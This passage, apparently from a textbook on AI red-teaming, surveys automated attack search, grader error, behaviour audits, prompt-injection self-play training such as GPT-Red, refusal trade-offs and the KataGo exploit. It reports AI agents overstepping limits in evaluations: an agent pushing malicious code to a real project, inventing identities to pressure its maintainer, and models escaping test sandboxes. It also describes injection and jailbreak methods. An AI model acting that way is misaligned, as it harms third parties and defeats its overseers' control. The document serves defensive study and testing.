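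This example has 12 cells, so 1,200 trials average 100 per cell. With three features of ten values each, there would be 1,000 cells and barely one trial for each. The search also can't separate failures that have the same features. If the assistant fails in two unrelated ways on long refund messages, the grid keeps only the worse failure. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied the method to language models, with the type of harm and the style of attack as features.

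### The most probable route to failure

A severe failure may need such an odd chain of events that it will never happen in practice, so *adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They counted it as a failure when two simulated aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

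The tester controls the random parts of a simulation, such as sensor errors and the other pilot's manoeuvres. Let *s* be the state of the simulation at each moment and *a* the disturbance that the tester chooses. The objective is to

maximise Σ ln p(a(t) | s(t)), summed over t = 1 to T, provided that the run ends in a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search finds the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Suppose a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the pedestrian sprints into the road from a standstill, with a probability of one in a million. In the second, the pedestrian hesitates, a sensor slightly misjudges the distance and the pedestrian steps forward. If each of these three events has a probability of 5%, given the events before it, the sequence's probability is 0.05³, or 1 in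 8,000. The sums of logarithms are −13.8 and −9.0, so the search selects the second sequence.

Most runs end safely, so a program that learned only from collisions would have little to learn from. The usual reward therefore adds ln p at each step and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is smaller the closer a car comes to hitting a pedestrian, so the program can also learn from runs without a collision. In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

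A system's failure rate includes the probability of every route to failure. A thousand other routes with a probability of one in a million each would together be eight times as likely as the 1-in-8,000 route. The method also needs a believable model of the disturbances. Engineers can measure how often a sensor misreads a distance, but nobody has an equally good estimate of how often a user will send a particular paragraph to a chatbot. Perez and colleagues penalised unusual wording for a similar purpose, to favour questions to which the original model gave a higher probability.

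### Rejecting invalid cases

If the rules for what counts as a failure are too loose, a search program can produce cases that satisfy them without being real failures. For example, it may rewrite a harmful request until it is harmless, and a careless tester may record the helpful answer as a successful attack. Tan and colleagues use another model to check whether each rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning and aim. In a simulator, the equivalent check rejects scenarios in which a pedestrian moves faster than people can run.

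People make invalid attacks too. Anthropic invited outside experts to try to make its protected models carry out cyber attacks in a simulated environment, under rules that required the protected model to perform every step. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's testing, the experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic ruled 9 of them invalid because a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run some of the code. This cut the success rate from 50% to 9%. The nine cases may still matter, since real attackers can also use two models, but they don't show that the protected model can be made to perform every step.

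### When the grader is wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are real failures. A grader flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless cases, or 198. Only 100 of the 298 flagged cases, about a third, are real failures.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the total. If the grader catches a share *c* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless cases:

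true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

In this example, the formula gives (2.98% − 2%) / (100% − 2%) = 1%, the true failure rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the tester took that rate to be 1.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give a failure rate of 1.5%, which is 50% too high. Even with 1,000 harmless examples, the tester can measure a 2% false-alarm rate only with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

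Search makes the problem worse because it selects whatever the grader scores highly. If a program tries 100 harmless cases in each cell of a grid, and each case has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given cell is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A false alarm that scores 10 will also keep its place in the grid over a real failure that scores 7. Cases are therefore worth grading again before they enter the grid.

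A panel of graders can remove many false alarms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes hundreds of thousands of attacks on three Anthropic models. Five other models rechecked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them confirmed it. If each judge had a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, at least four would wrongly flag the same harmless case less than once in a million. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the real rate must be higher. The rule also misses some real failures. If each judge caught 80% of them, again independently, the panel would confirm only 74%.

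Asking the same judge several times helps less, because averaging smooths out random variation but leaves any consistent bias untouched. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) averaged three grades from one model for each answer. In the experiment, an agent worked to repair a model whose safety training had been removed. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen its final version. On the hidden questions, that version refused harmless requests 25 of 348 times (7.2%), exceeding the limit of five percentage points above the starting model, which had refused none.

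### Removing duplicates and checking a sample

A hundred failures may need one repair or fifty. Developers can start by grouping failures by wording, but grouping them by cause is more useful. In the shop example, the three failures that involve a document look different because they concern refunds, delivery and account details. If the developer corrects how the assistant reads documents and all three disappear, they had the same cause. Rerunning every saved failure after each repair is an easy way to find such groups.

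People should then read some cases from each group. If one kind of failure makes up 0.1% of the results, a random sample of 540 has a 58% chance of missing it. Reading ten cases from each of 54 groups takes the same effort and covers every kind that has its own group. They should also read the random sample of cases that the grader passed.

### Automated behaviour audits

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, applies most of these steps to conversations. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. A model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use. After many turns, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea with minutes of hands-on work, and it has used Petri to assess every Claude model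 since Sonnet 4.5.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first tests, on 14 models, found deception and whistleblowing. Some models tried to report a company for acts written to be plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Whether whistleblowing is a failure depends on what the company did and what authority the model had, so the judge's written criteria matter as much as the auditor's skill.

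Simulated tools keep the target away from real systems, but a target that detects the simulation may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several measures to make conversations more realistic.

Anthropic's Bloom, which followed Petri in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time, whereas Petri explores many at once. The researcher names a behaviour, and Bloom works out what would count as an example, writes scenarios to provoke it, runs them and grades the results. In Anthropic's check, the best of the judge models it tried ranked transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. Bloom measures how often the behaviour appears in scenarios that a model wrote to provoke it, so researchers can use the result to compare two models but not to estimate how often either misbehaves in ordinary use.

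### Anvil

Anvil is Anthropic's automated system for finding ways past the company's safeguards. It runs many copies of Claude in parallel, each of which attacks the target, reads the response and adapts. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, three months early.

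The main comparison used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the filters that block such requests. In 23 of the 24 combinations, Anvil found a more severe failure than any person had, and it tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that the result covers a narrow set of safeguards and comes from the company that built both Anvil and the filters. 智东西 reports that Anvil also achieved a higher average severity with the same number of requests, so its advantage didn't come only from sending more.

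People used a wider variety of attacks than Anvil. Researchers sampled attacks from both and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. However, Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. This supports keeping human testers for new ideas and using machines to develop them.

In the cyber test, Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations of task and model, with first successes taking between 30 minutes and three and a half hours. On a larger set of 124 tasks, it completed 118, while Anthropic's previous system completed 75 on a similar budget. The earlier system could rewind a conversation but had no tool for checking the filter's scores, so Anvil's better access probably explains part of the gain.

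Another test tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. Anvil's first substantial success came after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio rests on one first success for each side. If successes arrive at random, two equally good sides would produce a gap at least this large in Anvil's favour only once in 236 comparisons, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 6 to 9,000 times if successes arrive at random.

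Anvil also helps Anthropic compare new safeguards. With a saved set of 79 attack sessions, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions in the same order. Across successive versions of the filter, the number of requests needed for half the sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from Fable 5.1 fell from 33.8% to zero. Anthropic had made other improvements in the same period, so these gains can't all be attributed to Anvil.

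This kind of automated search needs an attacker without the usual restrictions. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards of the Claude model that ran Anvil, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anyone who runs such a search therefore has to control an unrestricted attacker as well as the system under test.

### Keeping the test contained

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had been trying to solve a cyber challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the agents' full ability.

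One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the danger and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

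AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

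In some runs, a mistake in the test instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents also crossed those limits when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people. AISI explains that the need for such an instruction had not been clear, since developers already train these models to behave well.

The alert also came late, three days after the activity began on July 25. It came from general network security, because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access, and is building narrower network controls and monitors that can block an action while a test is running. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

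Closing the internet connection is not enough to contain agents, because they can find other ways out. A week before the AISI alert, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. That led Anthropic to search its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet connection to a misconfigured environment run by another company, and also cites Claude's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as a cause.

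In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes some tests less realistic, since many agents do most of their work on the web. Developers can replace real sites with simulated ones, as Petri does with tools, but the simulation has to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat it as a game.

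## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

In *adversarial training*, a system trains on the failures an attacker has found. The attacker can keep learning too, as Perez and colleagues suggested in 2022, so that both sides improve. The largest published attempt at this is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Smaller projects on open models show more clearly how the method can fail.

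GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. In an *indirect* injection, the attack is in something an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In a *direct* injection, a user writes a message to try to override the developer's rules, for example by getting a customer-service bot to reveal a password. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

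### The training loop

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained alongside a varied group of defender models. OpenAI describes seven steps in each round:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a private file.
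3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. It submits one, and the program discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program works out a separate reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

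Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a delivery date in a supplier's emails. The attacker may rewrite the body of one email to try to make the assistant send the customer list to an outside address. It can test several versions, but only the one it submits counts.

The rehearsals make the attacker much more successful. In one experiment, OpenAI compared independent attempts with sequential ones, where the attacker could revise after seeing the defender's response. For the same number of attempts, the attacker broke the defender's rules in more test cases when it could revise, and the advantage was greatest when it had many attempts. GPT-Red also learned to write scripts that test many variants of an attack at once.

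Most of the tasks, which include web research, email, calendars and programming, come from OpenAI's ordinary training. The company interrupts a task and lets the attacker edit what the defender is about to read. When OpenAI adds a new kind of task to its training, it can therefore turn those tasks into attack scenarios without writing the scenarios by hand.

### What the attacker may edit

In each round, the attacker may change a single tool response or a small set of ordinary files. It may not change anything with special authority, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did after an attack, and the probability the defender assigned to each word of its output. Few outside attackers would have that much information.

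Without these limits, the attacker could rewrite the user's request. The defender would then do something harmful because the user appeared to ask for it, and learning to resist would mean learning to ignore users. Programs and language models therefore check that each attack stays within the limits, and sometimes check its length and format too. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the defender needs for its task. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward, even if it succeeds against the defender.

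OpenAI judged these checks highly effective after inspecting examples, but its attackers still found gaps in the grading. In one test, the developer's rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although an ordinary user might make the same request. Attackers often used ambiguities like this one, and a defender that trains on them may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the developer.

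### Why the defender must finish its task

If the defender earned a reward only for resisting attacks, its best strategy would be to refuse all work. OpenAI therefore also requires it to complete the user's original task. The table shows a simplified version with rewards of 0 and 1.

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the injected instruction | 1 | 0 |
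| Ignores the instruction and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the instruction but does not finish the task | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a defender resists 90% of attacks and finishes 80% of its tasks when it resists. If only resistance were rewarded, it would average 0.9, while a second defender that refused everything would average 1. Under the rewards in the table, the first defender averages 0.72 and the second gets 0. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both sides earn nothing when the defender gives up on the task.

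GPT-Red also trained a little on *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to get help that the model's rules forbid. A rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. Checks reject any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The defender can always do well in these rounds by refusing, so other training has to keep it useful.

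### Whether training both sides helps

OpenAI tested the method on a smaller scale, with a defender from the GPT-5 series and an attacker that had not been trained to refuse requests. It trained the defender in three ways: against a frozen attacker, against a frozen attacker that could rehearse, and against an attacker that was also learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct injections held out from training. Rehearsal alone therefore does not explain the gain. But most of the held-out attacks came from other trained attackers, so the test favours a defender that has practised against one.

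OpenAI checked for cycling, in which the attacker would forget old tricks as it learned new ones, by saving copies of both models during training and testing the saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. By contrast, an attacker trained against one fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself. This is good evidence against cycling, but the test covered only one kind of task.

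A single defender did not keep the attacks varied, even when it was learning. In early runs the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attack, so OpenAI added more defenders, much as AlphaStar's league added opponents. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe for the weaknesses of the particular model it was attacking. However, attacks that work on only one model are less useful for training its successor. Because the nine defenders were frozen, the result concerns the variety of defenders, not the effect of training both sides.

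### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI then recreated scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition, which GPT-Red had not seen in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. These are percentages of scenarios rather than attempts, so they are not comparable with the competition's 3.2% success rate for attempts across all 13 models.

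Self-play explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote each attack without rehearsing, and did much better when it could rehearse. GPT-Red did better still. People in the competition could also rehearse, but they divided their effort among 13 models, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. OpenAI adds that people may invent scenarios and classes of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

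Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions gives a better measure of what the training added. Both models attacked a programming agent to steal data in ten held-out scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on a false claim of authority. This was a small test, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system.

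### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-Red did not learn by playing against GPT-5.6. OpenAI split one collection of attacks by how often they had succeeded against another model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each area of work, and the whole area of programming agents, out of training. On these held-out tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% in the weakest area, where OpenAI had selected the attacks for their strength, to 89% in the best.

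In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition scenarios and could rehearse them on each model. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported average success rates in OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, the largest version, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the smaller Terra and Luna. At 3.77%, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding within about 18 tries. Direct attacks had a 0.05% success rate against Sol.

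These rates may be too low, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often, so 4% is not an upper limit on how often the model can be exploited. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the exercise without its products' other safeguards, which would stop some attacks.

The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats an outsider's instruction as its own earlier conclusion. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a difficult set of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had learned to prioritise developers' rules over users' messages, but not from attacks written by a trained attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so it is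 unknown how much of the gain GPT-Red caused.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the 2025 competition dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. An adaptive attacker still succeeded in nearly 4% of its attempts on the same kind of scenario, so the perfect score reflects the age of the human attacks more than the model's robustness.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has trained less on images, conversations with several turns and harmful requests. Consistent with this, OpenAI reports in GPT-5.6's system card, a public record of safety tests, that Sol resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. That test covered both harmful requests and conversations with several turns, since the attacker adapted over long conversations. Better resistance to injections therefore did not bring better resistance to jailbreaks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break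 its own models* reports that human testers still find things that GPT-Red misses.

### One model in both roles

The University of Washington's Self-RedTeam, first described in 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites some harmful requests to hide their purpose and some harmless ones to make them look suspicious. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

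Another model, the judge, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless request, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. With equal numbers of each kind of request, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, and one that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one averages 2.

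Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game. The judge gives an unsafe answer a score *r* of −1, a refusal 0 and any other safe answer at least 0. The attacker π(A) and the defender π(D) then play for the average score:

min over π(A), max over π(D), of E[r]

The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, every answer the defender gives is safe. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to one request. The attacker could send only that request and bring the average down to −1. A defender that refused everything would average 0, so the original defender would gain by switching, and the pair could not have been at equilibrium.

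The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates a response as safe. The proof also doesn't guarantee a useful model, because a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best safe answer. In practice, keeping the defender useful depends on the harmless requests used in training.

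In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by self-play and another on a fixed set of attacks. They also trained both copies on ordinary conversations. The self-play defender was on average 17.33% safer, in relative terms, across several benchmarks. On a hard set of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the rate of harmful answers fell from 50.5% to 37.2%. On the DAN benchmark, it rose from 10.4% to 10.6%.

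The defender trained on fixed attacks had reached almost perfect safety scores during training, so its developers could not have predicted from those scores that it would do worse on new attacks. The defender trained through self-play was still vulnerable to X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns, which succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 76% before training.

### The price of refusing too much

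*Over-refusal* means refusing requests that a system should carry out. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example from another defence, LLM-LAT, which made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly safe. However, the share of harmless but alarming-looking questions that the model answered, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the same model answered 94.8% of them.

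Microsoft's AdvGRPO uses separate models for attacker and defender and updates them in turn, ten steps at a time. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward the defender for safe replies to attacks and for helpful, detailed replies to harmless requests. They compared AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two models on comparisons between good and bad replies. All the defenders in the paper's table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

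| Defender | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
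| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a defender that was safer but refused more harmless requests. AdvGame was the safest overall and the most likely to refuse XSTest's harmless questions. No method was best on every measure, so a developer has to decide how many more refusals of harmless requests to accept for a given gain in safety.

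The figures for Self-RedTeam need some caution, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took them from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report that their own 7-billion-parameter defender answered 96.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 82.8% in the figures from AdvGame. The training or test set-up must have differed, and the 13.2-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

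TriPlay-RL, a system from Tan and colleagues, reduces the attacker's reward for repeating itself. It gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. If an attempted reply has a probability *q* of being safe and helpful and is otherwise unsafe, its expected reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so answering earns more than refusing whenever *q* is above 50%. A 50% threshold may be acceptable for questions about cooking, but not for questions about poisons. A penalty of −9 for unsafe replies would raise the threshold to 90%, but would also lead to more refusals.

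OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected and that tests for over-refusal showed no problem. It gives no refusal rates with that statement, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-5.6 with the defenders in the table.

### When the attacks become alike

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that did not work. Training the defender as well reduces the repetition. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though it started from varied requests. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

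Tan and colleagues separated the effect of training both sides from the effect of a penalty for repetition. They scored the variety of 1,000 attacks from each version of their attacker, where 0 meant the attacks were nearly identical. They also tried the attacks on two models, one easy to break and one hard.

| Defender and judge also learn | Penalty for repetition | Variety | Success against the weaker model | Success against the stronger model |
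|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Letting the other models learn increased the variety of attacks far more than the penalty did. The most repetitive attacker had the highest success rate against the weaker model but almost never succeeded against the stronger one. A developer who tested only against the weaker model would therefore choose the worst of the four attackers.

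AdvGRPO shows that training the defender alongside the attacker does not always prevent diversity collapse. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies. A bonus for less predictable wording increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. A second method kept the choice of words from narrowing but left the main strategy unchanged. Both remedies act on individual words, but an attacker can word the same trick in many ways. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead, or training against several defenders, as OpenAI did.

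The AdvGRPO defenders remained weak on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks, perhaps because the attacker rarely used the styles it contains. The better defender still gave harmful answers to 24.0% of the DAN prompts, down from 39.3% before training. The difference from Self-RedTeam may also come from the training data, since AdvGRPO drew its harmful goals from one fairly focused benchmark, while Self-RedTeam used 13,000 harmful requests. Nobody has tested the two algorithms on the same data, so it isn't clear whether the algorithm or the data matters more.

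### What it costs

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. Rehearsals account for much of the computing power this kind of attacker needs. If the attacker tries 15 drafts on the defender before submitting one, the defender has to run 16 times and learns from only one of those runs. OpenAI can reuse a finished attacker to test and help train later models, which spreads the computing over more than one model.

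The method needs only modest computing power at a smaller scale. Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks, and each experiment ran for two to four hours on four graphics processors. When both methods also trained on ordinary conversations, they took almost the same time. Using a language model to judge replies takes more computation, and a small judge can be inaccurate. In TriPlay-RL, the judge learned to sort replies into unsafe, refusing and helpful. After training, the version with 14 billion parameters was right 98.2% of the time, but the one with 4 billion was right only 56.2%. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can grow as the three models keep training on one another's output.

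The attacker's starting strength also matters. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. Almost every attack failed, which gave the defender little to learn from, so the researchers trained the attacker alone first. The average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the finished defender was 21.8% with this stage and 32.1% without it, though results varied widely among the three runs.

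### Holding a strong attacker

A model that can successfully attack most other models would be valuable to criminals. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases, so that those models learn to resist the attacks without learning to write them.

Secrecy protects GPT-Red's particular skills, but the general method is public. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its developers, told reporters that others would not find it easy to train such an attacker. That is probably true of an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, but others can train weaker ones. A 14-billion-parameter attacker from Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded on about 90% of harmful goals against GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in conversations of up to five turns. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three small models it had not encountered in training. Attackers that had only had their safety training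 removed succeeded at most 55% of the time, so the attack training supplied skills that they lacked.

Self-RedTeam trains the same model to attack and to defend, so anyone who releases the defender also releases a model that has practised writing attacks. A user might be able to get it to write them with the right instructions. GPT-Red and AdvGRPO avoid this by using separate models, but these need more memory. A developer who uses a shared model should test it as an attacker before releasing it.

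## Judging what a test result shows

A system can score almost perfectly against the attacks it trained on and still fail against new ones, so a good score means little unless we know who attacked the system and how hard they tried. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. Researchers have attacked it repeatedly since 2022, its developers have repaired it, and every game gives a definite result.

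*Average-case* performance is how well a system does on the inputs it usually meets. *Worst-case* performance is how well it does on the inputs an opponent would choose. Let f(x) be 1 if input *x* makes the system fail and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be the usual mix of inputs:

average-case failure rate = E[f(x)], with x drawn from D

worst-case failure = max f(x), over every x that an attacker can produce

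The worst-case failure rate is 1 if an attacker can reach even one input that makes the system fail. Almost every complex system has such an input, so in practice what matters is how much effort it takes to find one.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing itself and training its network on the results of a tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the weights.

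The attacker's network started from random weights and would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo. The team therefore started it against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. Once the attacker could beat the strongest network, the team gradually increased KataGo's search.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of what KataGo had used. It won on a technicality, by leaving a few weak stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed too early and so scored nothing for that area under the rules. The team stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change.

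Researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

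The table shows this attacker's results against KataGo without the passing repair. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations KataGo runs before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so nobody could use that much search as a routine defence. The 72% figure comes from 50 games, so its standard error is about six percentage points. The difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that.

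The attacker beats KataGo but is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rare among the strongest players. If the players take turns to move first and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the attacker's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

People can also learn the attacker's strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. People who adapted the strategy by hand have beaten both. The attacker's win rates were therefore low because it was tuned to KataGo, not because the other two programs were safer.

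### Why self-play missed the weakness

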